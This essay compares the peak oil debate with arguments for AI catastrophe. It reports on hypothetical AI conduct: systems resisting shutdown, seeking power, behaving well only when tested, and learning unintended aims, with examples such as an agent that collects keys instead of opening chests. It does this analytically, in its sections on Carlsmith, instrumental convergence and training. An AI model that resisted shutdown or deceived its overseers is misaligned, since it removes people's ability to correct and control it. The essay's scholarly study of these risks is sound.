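# Peak oil as a test case for arguments about AI catastrophe

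## What the peak oil and AI catastrophe arguments claim

Peak oil is the point when world oil production reaches its maximum and then declines permanently. The term also refers to the movement that warned of it. Its members, some of them oil geologists, believed that the peak was near and the world was unprepared, and a few expected industrial society to break down afterwards. Public interest has risen and fallen with the price of oil. Interest was high in the 1970s, faded in the late 1980s and returned between 2004 and 2014, according to *Peak Oil Will Get Us First Anyway*, a chapter of *The Citizen's Guide to Climate Success*. American shale oil then pushed the subject out of the news, but the movement survives. In August 2026 the nonprofit Post Carbon Institute published *Peak Oil for Gen Z* on its website Resilience, urging a new generation to start adapting to a future with less energy.

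People who warn of AI catastrophe expect AI to outperform humans soon, fear that it will pursue aims nobody intended, and think humanity may get no chance to undo the result. Critics cite peak oil as a case where intelligent people described a plausible mechanism and predicted a catastrophe that did not happen. Some parts of the peak oil argument were right, so the strength of the comparison depends on which part failed.

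Oil forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of AI catastrophe. Producers have counted their barrels for more than 150 years, so anyone can compare an old forecast with the record. An AI catastrophe would happen at most once, so there is no series of past catastrophes from which to work out a rate. The world as a whole can also pass its final oil peak only once, but single fields and whole countries have peaked separately, and forecasters can learn from them. Even so, Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues (2009), in *Global Oil Depletion*, a review of the evidence for the UK Energy Research Centre, found that pessimists thought the global situation had no precedent, while optimists pointed to a long history of failed predictions of the end of oil. Disputes about AI divide in much the same way.

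### Stocks, flows and the vocabulary of oil

A stock is an amount, such as the barrels of oil underground, and a flow is an amount per unit of time, such as barrels a day. In 2008 the world's flow of liquid fuels averaged 82.3 million barrels a day. Colin Campbell, a British geologist who helped to found the Association for the Study of Peak Oil, compared depletion to a glass of beer that "starts full and ends empty". The comparison is a little misleading, because a drinker can take the last mouthful as fast as the first, while an oil field produces its last barrels slowly. For Sorrell and colleagues, the key point in the debate was that the size of the resource matters less than the rate at which producers can get it out.

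They found that a region's yearly output has rarely exceeded 5% of its remaining recoverable oil. They also estimated the decline rate, the yearly percentage by which output from existing fields falls, to be at least 4% across all fields then in production and at least 6.5% across fields past their peaks. At those rates, the industry had to add about 3 million barrels a day of new capacity every year to keep output level, which amounts to adding Saudi Arabia's capacity every three years.

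Reserves are known oil that companies can produce profitably with present methods and prices, so a higher price can enlarge them even though nothing underground has changed. The ultimately recoverable resource, or URR, is all the oil a region will ever produce. It is the sum of past output, present reserves, later upward revisions to the estimates for known fields, and oil not yet discovered. Only past output is measured directly. When Sorrell and colleagues wrote, the world had produced 1,128 billion barrels of conventional oil through 2007, and estimates of the URR ran from 2,000 to 4,300 billion. At the 2008 rate of roughly 30 billion barrels a year, the low estimate would leave about 29 years of supply and the high one more than a century. Neither figure is a forecast, because output would not hold steady for decades and then stop overnight.

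Conventional oil flows from ordinary reservoirs. Unconventional oil includes the shale oil that drillers release by fracturing rock, the oil sands of western Canada and the very heavy oil of Venezuela. Geologists knew about these deposits for decades but left them out of supply estimates because extraction was impossible or too expensive. Estimates began to include them as costs fell and prices rose. *Peak Oil Will Get Us First Anyway* reports that the oil company BP raised its figure for Canada from 40 billion barrels in 1990 to 180 billion in 2000, and for Venezuela from 75 billion in 2000 to 300 billion in 2010.

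The history of the United States shows why the distinction matters. American output peaked around 1970, close to the date the geologist M. King Hubbert had forecast in 1956 from a bell-shaped curve, and fell to about 5 million barrels a day by 2008. Shale drilling then doubled output within a decade, and the US government's energy statisticians expect a record 13.8 million barrels a day of crude in 2026 (Enerdata, *US crude oil production set to reach record 13.8 mb/d in 2026*, 2026). The peak Hubbert forecast was real, but it applied only to the kinds of oil he had counted.

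Even a large fall in output does not by itself show that oil has peaked. World supply set a record of 109 million barrels a day in September 2025, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises oil demand forecast upward on improving economic outlook*. War in Iran then disrupted exports through the Strait of Hormuz, and from March to September 2026 output averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. The oil had stayed in the ground because ships could not safely carry it. By October output was back to 105.4 million, according to figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). The OPEC+ group of exporters had by then regained 97% of its pre-war volume, as BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) reported. Nobody can know yet whether September 2025 will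 remain the highest month ever. The definition of a peak requires output to fall for good, so people can recognise one only years after it has passed.

### Five claims about oil

"Peak oil" was never a single claim. People who used the phrase could mean any of these, each stronger than the last:

1. Oil is finite, so output must someday peak.
2. Analysts can calculate the date.
3. The date is near.
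4. Substitutes will come too late.
5. Society will collapse.

The claim about finitude needs almost no facts. Output began at zero, and its total over all time cannot exceed the URR, so it must eventually fall back towards zero, with a peak somewhere in between. This reasoning holds for any finite stock, but it doesn't show when the peak will come or what will cause it. Output could peak because producers cannot pump faster or because customers want less. The IEA has modelled a case in which countries' response to the Hormuz crisis steepens the decline of oil and gas, as Evans reported in *IEA* (2026), an article for the climate website Carbon Brief. A peak followed by that kind of decline would hardly be the one the peak oil movement feared.

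A structural claim is a claim that an outcome follows from lasting features of a system, whatever events occur. The finitude of oil is one example. Sorrell and colleagues made a more detailed structural claim about regions. They argued that output in any region must rise to a peak or plateau and then fall, because single fields rise and fall, a few very large fields hold much of the oil, and explorers tend to find and drain those fields early. Of some 70,000 fields in the world, about 25 supplied a quarter of all crude oil and about 100 supplied half. A war or a recession can change the date of a regional peak but not the reasons for it. The claim that closing the Strait of Hormuz would cut supply is not structural, because it depends on an event and doesn't apply if the strait stays open.

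A forecaster can make a structural claim without predicting particular events. But because such claims have no dates, rising output in any year is compatible with a later peak. The danger is that someone whose dated forecast has failed can fall back on the undated claim, which was true all along, and feel that little has gone wrong.

Sorrell and colleagues thought a model could date the global peak in conventional oil to within about a decade, but no more precisely, and only if it was given a value for the URR and nothing disrupted the market. Their own range for the peak was 2009 to 2031. It was surprisingly insensitive to the URR, since an extra billion barrels delayed the peak by only a few days. They judged a peak before 2030 likely and saw a significant risk of one before 2020. So people could believe the peak was near without taking the gloomiest view of how much conventional oil there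 was, though that belief depended a good deal on counting only conventional oil. *Peak Oil Will Get Us First Anyway* cites the *Global Energy Assessment*, an international study from 2012, for a total of five trillion barrels when shale, oil sands, heavy oil and improved recovery from old fields are included, and concludes that people have burned only about a sixth of the oil available.

The claim about substitutes concerns whether countries can build alternatives as fast as oil production declines. Robert Hirsch, who led a 2005 study for the US Department of Energy, argued that large programmes would have to begin at least twenty years before the peak to prevent serious shortfalls. Sorrell and colleagues objected that he had overlooked options such as electric vehicles and public transport. They added that his assumed decline of 2% a year after the peak was modest, which would have led him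 to understate the problem. Optimists expected rising prices to bring new supply without any such programme.

The last claim is that society would collapse. In 2006 the novelist Kurt Vonnegut predicted that school buses, fire engines and food trucks would stop running, and he called this the end of the world. *Peak Oil Will Get Us First Anyway* opens with a man in the mountains of New Mexico who had prepared for collapse with an underground bunker, solar panels, a still for making fuel, and six horses in case the fuel ran out. The chapter says he was not typical, since most people who worried about peak oil did not expect collapse.

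A person can consistently accept that oil is finite and reject collapse, because each step from one to the other needs its own premise. Suppose someone is certain that oil must peak. She gives even odds to each of three premises: that the peak is near, that substitutes will be late if it is, and that late substitutes would make society collapse. She then puts the chance of collapse by this route at one in eight. Her estimate doesn't depend on whether the date of the peak can be calculated, since an unforeseen peak would do at least as much harm. Sorrell and colleagues held a similar middle position. They called regional peaks inevitable, thought a global peak likely within two decades, and feared major economic damage, but did not study the consequences of a shortage.

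### Five claims about AI

The argument for AI catastrophe also comes apart into claims of rising strength:

1. AI that outperforms people at nearly every task is possible.
2. It is near.
3. It may have aims that conflict with ours.
4. People will fail to correct it.
5. The loss is permanent.

The usual argument that AI could match or surpass human abilities is that the human brain is a physical system, and no known law would stop a machine from doing what it does or doing it better. Like the claim that oil is finite, this is a structural claim without a date. It is also weaker, because oil production must peak if oil is finite, but people may never choose to build such AI even if it is possible.

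Predictions that AI capable of causing a catastrophe will arrive soon are based on extrapolating trends, as peak oil forecasts were. The trends in this case are growth in AI capabilities and in the computing power behind them. Some people also raise the possibility of an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins once AI systems do the research that improves AI. If that happened, such AI would arrive sooner than earlier trends suggest. Peak oil forecasters had no comparable reason to expect the peak to come sooner than their trends implied.

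The claim about aims has no counterpart in the oil argument. It concerns misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its makers and users did not intend. Developers train a modern system by adjusting a vast set of internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its aims in directly, and more than one aim can produce the same scores. For example, a system that learns from the approval of human graders might come to aim at doing good work or at winning approval. The two aims look alike as long as the graders can check the work, but lead to different behaviour when the work becomes too hard to check. Most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so even a system with harmless-sounding aims has a reason to resist the people in charge of it. This reasoning is also structural, because it rests on how developers train such systems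 and would apply whichever company built one.

Engineers routinely correct faulty products, so proponents of the argument for AI catastrophe offer several reasons to expect failure in this case. A capable system might behave well whenever it detected a test, whereas an oil deposit cannot deliberately mislead the geologists surveying it. The system might also act faster than its overseers could respond, or competition might push companies and governments to keep using a system they had grounds to distrust.

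A permanent catastrophe here means human extinction or a lasting loss of people's control over their own future. An AI accident that killed many people and led to reform would be terrible but not permanent in this sense. Someone can expect powerful AI soon, and expect some of it to be misaligned, without expecting a permanent catastrophe. They may think people will notice the trouble and fix it, much as someone could expect an early oil peak and trust high prices to deal with it. Some philosophers assign probabilities to steps like these and multiply them to estimate how likely a permanent catastrophe is, allowing for the chance that people fix the problem first.

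In the oil argument, much more has to go wrong before falling output causes a collapse, because output can fall for years while society adapts. In the AI argument, little more has to go wrong once a system more capable than people has aims that conflict with theirs and nobody can correct it. Objections to the claim that peak oil leads to collapse therefore do not apply unchanged to AI, and the AI case depends mostly on the earlier claims about aims and correction.

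### Five questions for both arguments

To ask whether the pessimists were right is to run these claims together. Five narrower questions keep them apart.

1. Was the decisive quantity measured or assumed? The decisive quantity is the one uncertain number on which an argument's conclusion mostly depends. For oil the natural candidate is the URR, and Sorrell and colleagues noted that estimates of it had trended upwards for fifty years. For AI a candidate is the chance that a highly capable system ends up with aims that conflict with ours and escapes correction. No instrument reads that off.

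2. Does the threat set off its own correction in time? A response that a threat provokes and that reduces the threat is corrective feedback. Geologists identified the Bakken shale of North Dakota in 1953 and companies ignored it for half a century. Prices began to climb in 2003, and by 2015 the Bakken yielded over a million barrels a day. The words "in time" matter, however, and Sorrell and colleagues were unsure that markets would signal depletion early enough. With AI, the doubt is whether failures will be visible while people can still act on them.

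3. Have the argument's intermediate predictions come true? Before a global oil peak one should see discoveries dwindle and one region after another pass its own maximum. Before an AI catastrophe one would expect lesser versions of the same trouble, such as systems that cheat on their tests or mislead the people who supervise them. Success at this stage supports the mechanism. It lends much less support to the final step.

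4. Does the harm follow from the event? A peak is a fact about barrels per day, and collapse is a fact about people, so some account has to connect them. Sudden losses of supply, like that of 2026, allow a partial check on the connection. The AI argument builds most of the harm into the event, which moves the burden onto showing that the event will occur.

5. Did the warners say what would prove them wrong, and revise when it happened? A forecaster who names a year takes a risk that one who says "someday" does not. Moving the year afterwards is no disgrace if the forecaster explains which number was wrong and what follows for the rest of the argument. The standard applies equally to the other side, to the optimist who promised cheap oil and the sceptic who named a task that no machine would ever do.

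## Hubbert's model of oil production

The best-known peak oil forecast is a good test of the first question, whether anyone had measured the decisive quantity. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) argued that crude oil output in the United States would peak between about 1965 and 1970. He was then a senior geologist at Shell's research company, and he presented the paper in San Antonio, Texas, at a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. His argument relied on simple geometry and one uncertain number, the URR of the United States.

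### The argument of 1956

Hubbert began with the growth of American crude output, which rose by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. The country produced 100 million barrels in 1903. Ten more doublings would have multiplied that by about a thousand, to 100 billion barrels a year, nearly twice what the country had produced in its entire history up to 1955. No finite deposit can support growth like that for long. Such growth also makes a resource look safer than it is. Producers took 80 years to extract the first half of all the oil the United States had produced by the end of 1955, and only 16 years to extract the second half.

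Since oil is finite, the curve of yearly output against time must begin and end at zero. The area under the curve up to any date equals all the oil produced by then, so the area under the whole curve equals the URR. Subtracting the oil produced so far from an estimate of the URR gives the area under the rest of the curve.

Hubbert drew his American production curve on a grid where each rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels. A URR of 150 billion gave him six rectangles, and producers had already used a little more than two. The rest of the curve, including the long decline of old reservoirs, had to fit into the remaining area, slightly less than four rectangles. He found it almost impossible to draw such a curve without a peak at about 1965. An extra 50 billion barrels, equal to eight fields the size of East Texas, moved the peak only to about 1970. The same method, with a URR of 1,250 billion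 barrels, put the world peak at about 2000.

He drew these curves by hand, without an equation. In a 1982 paper published by the American standards agency now called NIST, he invited doubters to draw their own and told them that theirs could not look very different. He also recalled that the forecast caused a stir because he had shown that two beliefs held by industry leaders were inconsistent. They already believed that the URR lay between 150 and 200 billion barrels, and that no shortage was likely before 2000 because two or three times as much oil remained as the industry had ever produced.

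The 1956 paper supports the first three of the five claims about oil: output must peak, analysts can calculate when, and the U.S. peak was near. Hubbert did not predict collapse. He wrote that the country did not have to run out of liquid fuel, since industry could make it from more plentiful fossil fuels, and he devoted the later part of the paper to nuclear power.

### The logistic equation

By 1962 Hubbert had tried several formulas on the American record and found that one fitted far better than the others. It was the logistic equation, which the Belgian demographer Pierre-François Verhulst had devised in the 1830s to describe the growth of populations:

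dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q/U)

Here Q is all the oil produced so far, U is the URR, and dQ/dt is the yearly output, also written P. The constant r is the growth rate at the start, when Q is tiny. The term rQ makes output grow in proportion to the oil already produced, and the bracket slows it as the oil runs down.

In the NIST paper, Hubbert used a parabola because it is the simplest expression that gives zero output both when Q is 0 and when Q equals U, not because geology requires it. A parabola is highest midway between its zeros, so output peaks at Q = U/2, when half the oil has been extracted. Putting U/2 into the equation gives a peak rate of rU/4.

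Solving the equation also gives the number of years until the peak:

t = (1/r) × ln((U − Q)/Q)

At the end of 1955, Q was 53 billion barrels. If U is 150 billion, then (150 − 53)/53 is 1.83, and its natural logarithm is 0.60. If r is 6% a year, dividing 0.60 by 0.06 gives about ten years until the peak.

| URR (billion barrels) | Peak year | Peak output (billion barrels a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1966 | 2.25 |
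| 200 | 1973 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 1987 | 6.0 |

Doubling the URR from 200 to 400 billion barrels delays the peak by only 14 years because growth is exponential. An industry growing at 6% a year doubles its total past output about every 12 years, so a second supply as large as the first would last only about 12 more years. In the formula, doubling a very large U adds ln 2/r, or 11.6 years, and the delay is somewhat longer when U is smaller relative to Q. The 14-year delay assumes that r stays at 6%. Adjusting r for each URR to match the actual 1955 output of 2.42 billion barrels puts the peaks in 1964, 1972 and 1991, so the same doubling delays the peak by 19 years.

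This insensitivity is the model's main strength. Two people could disagree by a factor of two about how much oil there was and still expect a peak within the same couple of decades. But if very different values of U lead to similar dates, a correctly predicted date is poor evidence for any one of them.

The equation also offers a way to estimate U from past data. Dividing both sides by Q gives:

P/Q = r − (r/U)Q

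On a graph of P/Q against Q, this is a straight line that starts at r on the vertical axis and reaches zero where Q equals U. A forecaster can plot past data, draw a line through the points and read off the URR. For example, in 1955 American output was 2.42 billion barrels and the running total was 53 billion, so P/Q was 4.6%. In 1971 output was 3.18 billion and the total was 96 billion, so P/Q was 3.3%. The line through these two points starts at 6.1% and reaches zero at about 210 billion barrels. Hubbert used 25 years of data on discoveries instead of output, and in the NIST paper he got 165 billion.

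Such a wide gap between two readings of the same industry is a reason for caution, and so is a fit to the output record in Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's model*. A URR of 150 billion barrels matched the data best, but a value twice Hubbert's own choice matched them almost as well, so the quality of the fit gave no grounds for choosing between them.

### What the model assumes

The logistic equation depends on the assumptions that U is fixed, output goes through a single cycle, the decline mirrors the growth, and geology rather than demand limits output. The symmetry assumption matters least. Hubbert said repeatedly that the curve need not be symmetric, and that he used a symmetric one for the United States because it fitted the data. In his hand-drawn curves of 1956, he put most of any extra oil into the decline, so his peak for 200 billion barrels came three years before the one in the table.

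The assumption of a single cycle is a more serious problem, and the best evidence against it is in Hubbert's own paper. He used two states to show how output behaves in old oil regions. Ohio's output rose steeply from 1884, peaked three times in the 1890s and then declined slowly for decades. Illinois had two peaks, thirty years apart. Glacial debris covers most of the state, so the first explorers had few exposed rocks to guide them, and within about five years they had found most of the oil they could find from surface rocks. Output peaked at about 35 million barrels a year around 1909 and then fell. In 1937 companies began a new search with the seismograph, which maps buried rock using reflected waves, and by 1940 output had reached about 145 million barrels a year. A forecaster who had fitted a single curve to Illinois in 1930 would have concluded that its oil was nearly gone.

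Hubbert wrote that output passes through "one or several maxima" before it falls to zero. He used the area argument to forecast a third cycle in Illinois, because geologists expected the state to yield about 4 billion barrels in total and producers had extracted less than half of that. The third cycle came when companies flooded old fields with water, and output reached about 80 million barrels a year.

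In *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, Deming (2023) treats the admission about several maxima as fatal. He argues that if a curve can have more than one peak, nobody can know that a given peak is the last, so a forecast from a single curve has little or no value. He accuses Hubbert of assuming without justification that the United States would behave like Ohio and not like Illinois. Ohio itself no longer has a single peak, since it produced more than 27 million barrels in 2019, above its peak of the 1890s.

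Hubbert argued in the NIST paper that a small region has an irregular production curve because a few fields dominate it, while a country has thousands of fields whose ups and downs tend to cancel, leaving one smooth peak. The argument holds as long as the ups and downs are independent. It fails when a new technique opens up the same kind of rock in many places at once, as shale drilling did after 2008.

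Deming's conclusion is still too strong. A forecast can be useful without being certain, and American production did not exceed its 1970 peak for 48 years. Sterman and Richardson (1983), in *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, tested Hubbert's method on a simulated world where they had set the true amount of oil themselves. The method could give an accurate estimate as early as twenty years before the global peak. Estimates by geological analogy, the approach of the US Geological Survey (USGS), were too high. The result depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real industry, but it shows that the method can work in advance.

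Hubbert's defenders reply that he was forecasting conventional crude, found and produced by the methods of his day. His text supports them, since he defined his American total as oil "producible by methods now in use" and counted oil shale separately, at 1,000 billion barrels. Oil shale contains a solid precursor of oil and differs from the shale that drillers now fracture. A defence of Hubbert in AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, attributes the extra oil produced between 1985 and 2000 largely to Alaska, which the 1956 estimate left out, and to waters far off the Gulf Coast.

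This reply defends the forecast by limiting it to one kind of oil, but the success of such a forecast cannot show that oil in general is scarce. Hubbert considered better techniques and correctly judged that none could move the peak much within 10 or 15 years. He also expected them only to slow the decline afterwards, which looked right for half a century and then proved badly wrong.

The remaining assumption is that geology sets the pace of production. In 1962, according to Oil & Gas Journal, American wells produced 7.1 million barrels a day while another 3.6 million barrels a day of capacity stood idle. The rising side of the curve therefore reflected how much oil companies could sell under the rules of the time, as well as how much they could pump. Demand can shape the falling side too. Deming cites Pennsylvania's anthracite coal, whose output followed a symmetric curve but fell because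 customers stopped wanting it, while plenty was still in the ground.

### The dispute with McKelvey

The value of U was long disputed. Within about five years of the 1956 paper, published estimates for the United States rose from 150–200 billion barrels to 590 billion. Hubbert believed that people were raising the estimates to escape the prospect of an early peak, since little new information had appeared. Critics such as Richard Gonzalez gave other reasons for higher estimates. In 1957 he argued that better techniques and new discoveries would make even 200 billion look conservative, and he cited a government figure of 300 billion.

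Vincent McKelvey, assistant chief geologist of the USGS, supplied the agency's figure of 590 billion to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. Hubbert, who wrote the committee's 1962 report on energy, rejected the figure as impossible to reconcile with the industry's records, which pointed to 170 billion. McKelvey thought 590 billion was too low. In a letter of July 1962, quoted in Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*, he explained that it assumed companies would recover half the oil in the ground, and that 75–85% was a reasonable expectation for the long run.

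The two sides disagreed about how much oil existed as well as what share of it companies could recover. A total of 590 billion barrels at 50% recovery implies 1,180 billion in the ground. Hubbert estimated in 1956 that companies recovered about a third, so even his higher figure of 200 billion implied only about 600 billion in the ground. The larger estimate therefore assumed about twice as much oil and a recovery rate one and a half times as high.

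On the second point Hubbert had the better evidence. He explained in his NIST paper why geology alone cannot settle it. A geologist can estimate the volume of suitable rock, but the share of its pore space that holds oil varies enormously, from about 2% in the Los Angeles basin to about 0.02% on average across the lower 48 states. Only drilling reveals that share, so Hubbert looked at how much oil exploratory wells had found per foot drilled. The first 400 million feet yielded between 200 and 300 barrels a foot. By 1966 the yield was 35 barrels, and by 1978 it was under 9.

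If each foot of drilling finds a fixed share of the undiscovered oil, the yield per foot falls in proportion to the oil that remains. Explorers had found about 158 billion barrels by 1978. If the total had been 590 billion, nearly three-quarters would still have been undiscovered, and the yield should have dropped by about a quarter. It actually dropped by more than 95%. Finding the largest fields early steepens the fall, but hardly by that much. Hubbert extended the trend and estimated totals of 168, 172 and 163 billion barrels in three successive studies.

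McKelvey's strength was his concept of a resource. In a 1959 article quoted by Deming, he argued that ingenuity could increase usable resources "to an unpredictable extent". Priest (2014), in *Hubbert's peak*, places the feud within a longer contest between people who saw petroleum as a fixed stock and economists who held that the amount available depends on price. Hubbert accepted that a higher price would bring out more oil but thought the effect was easy to exaggerate. As long as people use oil for energy, he argued, production must stop when extracting a barrel takes more energy than the barrel contains, whatever the price. That limit is real, but it doesn't fix the URR at 170 billion barrels or any other number.

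Politics settled the dispute between McKelvey and Hubbert before the evidence was complete. McKelvey became director of the USGS in 1971, while Hubbert was working there. American output had just peaked, Hubbert's reputation soared, and in 1977 the Carter administration forced McKelvey out. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*, a 2014 conference paper, argues that both men's stubbornness denied the country a balanced assessment. McKelvey's agency overestimated supply, expecting domestic oil to meet demand beyond the end of the century. Hubbert underestimated it, since Americans had produced 239 billion barrels by the end of 2021, more than his estimate of the total that would ever be produced.

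### Was the URR measured?

In 1956 Hubbert assumed a figure for the total amount of recoverable oil. For the American mainland, he started with an estimate of 110 billion barrels from Lewis Weeks, a geologist at Standard Oil of New Jersey. He raised it to 130 billion because recovery had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore oil. He later called the estimates of that period "largely intuitive judgments". The world total was even less certain. Weeks had allowed 155 billion barrels for the whole Middle East, but by 1956 companies had proved at least 200 billion there, so Hubbert raised the Middle East estimate to 375 billion and described it as a rough order of magnitude.

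From 1962 Hubbert estimated the American URR from records of drilling, discovery and output. By 1980 his methods agreed so closely that he put the total at 163 billion barrels, plus or minus 2 billion. This agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because every method extrapolated from the history of one industry searching for one kind of oil. Hubbert allowed that errors about geology and technology together might add 20%, which would make about 196 billion. Americans had produced 239 billion barrels by 2021, but that figure includes oil from Alaska and from shale, both of which he had excluded. Comparing the two numbers is therefore somewhat unfair to him, though it does show that his estimate was too low as a guide to how much oil the country had left.

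The date of the 1970 peak depended only weakly on the URR, as the worked example shows, and more on steady growth up to the peak, which Hubbert could measure. The claim that output would never recover depended on there being no second cycle, which he had no way to measure. Two billion feet of exploratory drilling had shown that the familiar kind of oil was running out, but not whether drillers would learn to produce another kind.

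## The formal arguments for AI catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) makes the most explicit argument for AI catastrophe. It estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument depends on six uncertain numbers, each of which the paper estimates, while Hubbert's forecast of the American peak depended mainly on one.

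### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, focused on AI systems that can plan, outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and understand how power over people would help their plans. His probability for each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
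|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than systems that would not, and still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% |
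| 6. This outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying them gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the result a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives just under 2%. With Carlsmith's own low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate drifted between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but the notes he added to the report give only the new total, not revised figures for each premise.

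If the systems are certain to arrive and companies are certain to want them, the first two figures become 1, and the total rises only to about 10%. With those figures still at 1, raising premises 3 and 5, which Carlsmith put at 40% each, to 80% brings the total to about 40%, while lowering both to 10% brings it to 0.6%. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how hard it is to build a system that will not seek power and how likely people are to fail to contain one that does, and fast progress in AI does not settle either question.

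Carlsmith gave reasons for being unsure about both alignment and containment. He expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build. But a company needs only a system that doesn't seek power in the situations it encounters, and he was much less sure how hard that would be to build. On containment, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing all control.

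The more premises an argument has, the more likely it is to understate the overall probability, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tested for it by compressing his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he chose both sets of figures and knew the first answer when he chose the second. Hubbert's separate estimates of the URR agreed closely for a similar reason. Carlsmith also pointed out that his overall probability is a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false.

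### Why many different goals might lead to power

Premise 3 is plausible only if many goals would give an AI system a reason to seek power. The usual argument that they would is called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard version in 2012, arguing that some things, such as survival and resources, would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

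Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's statement moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe also depends on a stronger claim, that many AI systems will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. An agent could seek some power without going that far, just as most people want some money but very few want to rule the world.

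Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. They assigned rewards to the states, shuffled the rewards among the states, and counted how many shuffles made each action the best one, so they did not have to assume a particular goal.

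In a simple example, an agent must choose once between shutting down, which leaves it in one state forever, and staying on, which lets it settle in either of two other states. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Shutting down is best only in the two assignments that give the shutdown state the 3, so staying on is best in the other four. If staying on offered nine states instead of two, it would be best in nine-tenths of the assignments. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for more complicated environments. If one action leads to at least as many possible futures as another, at least as many reward assignments favour it. Shutdown usually offers a single future, so the best policy avoids it under most assignments. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

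Thorstad accepts the theorems but disputes the conclusions drawn from them. In the theorems, power means the ability to collect reward, whatever the reward is for, so an agent that wants to save whales also seeks power in this sense. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people could not stop an AI system that was already trying to take over, but it does not explain why the system would try.

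He also proposes replacing the off switch with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most shuffles favour going there, and engineers could make agents safe by offering it to them. A defender can sensibly reply that an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them about equally, but would then be giving up the method of counting states, on which the result about shutdown depends.

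Thorstad's most damaging objection is that counting the ways to shuffle rewards among outcomes doesn't give a probability. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on those two outcomes gives a possible person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Similarly, the share of reward assignments that favour avoiding shutdown equals the chance of getting such an agent only if training is equally likely to produce any of them, and developers don't choose goals at random. The objection exposes a gap in the argument but doesn't show that the conclusion is false, since training could still favour dangerous goals for other reasons.

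Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* supposes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. It finds that rationality would still bias the agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's results also suggest some preference for keeping options open, but removing humans from power might reduce an agent's options, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to deal with.

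The best recent defence of instrumental convergence is limited. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that several versions of power are convergent goals, but also that no such goal can rank all the options an agent might face. It argues that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This partly answers the bank example, because the gain from robbing a bank is small compared with the gain from controlling everything. It also means the argument is strongest for systems far more powerful than any yet observed.

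### Whether training produces the intended aims

The theorems leave open which aims training produces. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so good behaviour in training does not reveal the aims behind it. Their main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but people do not care above all about passing on genes. They enjoy sweet food and sex, and they have invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Similarly, a system that learned to please people might come to want something that resembled pleasing people only during training. If such a system became far more capable than humans, it could satisfy that want better without them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude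 that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

The evolution analogy plays the same role as random shuffling in the theorems, but it relies on a real case rather than a count of possible aims. In that case, a powerful selection process produced aims that did not match what it selected for. It is only one case, and how closely AI training resembles it is open to dispute. Carlsmith noted that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. He still found the comparison with evolution sobering.

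Laboratory examples show the same kind of failure on a small scale. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys but learned to value collecting the keys, and then ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another earned reward for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head. He thinks these examples are weak evidence about advanced systems, because the agents were very simple. A language model learns from a huge variety of text and can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sound moral reasons.

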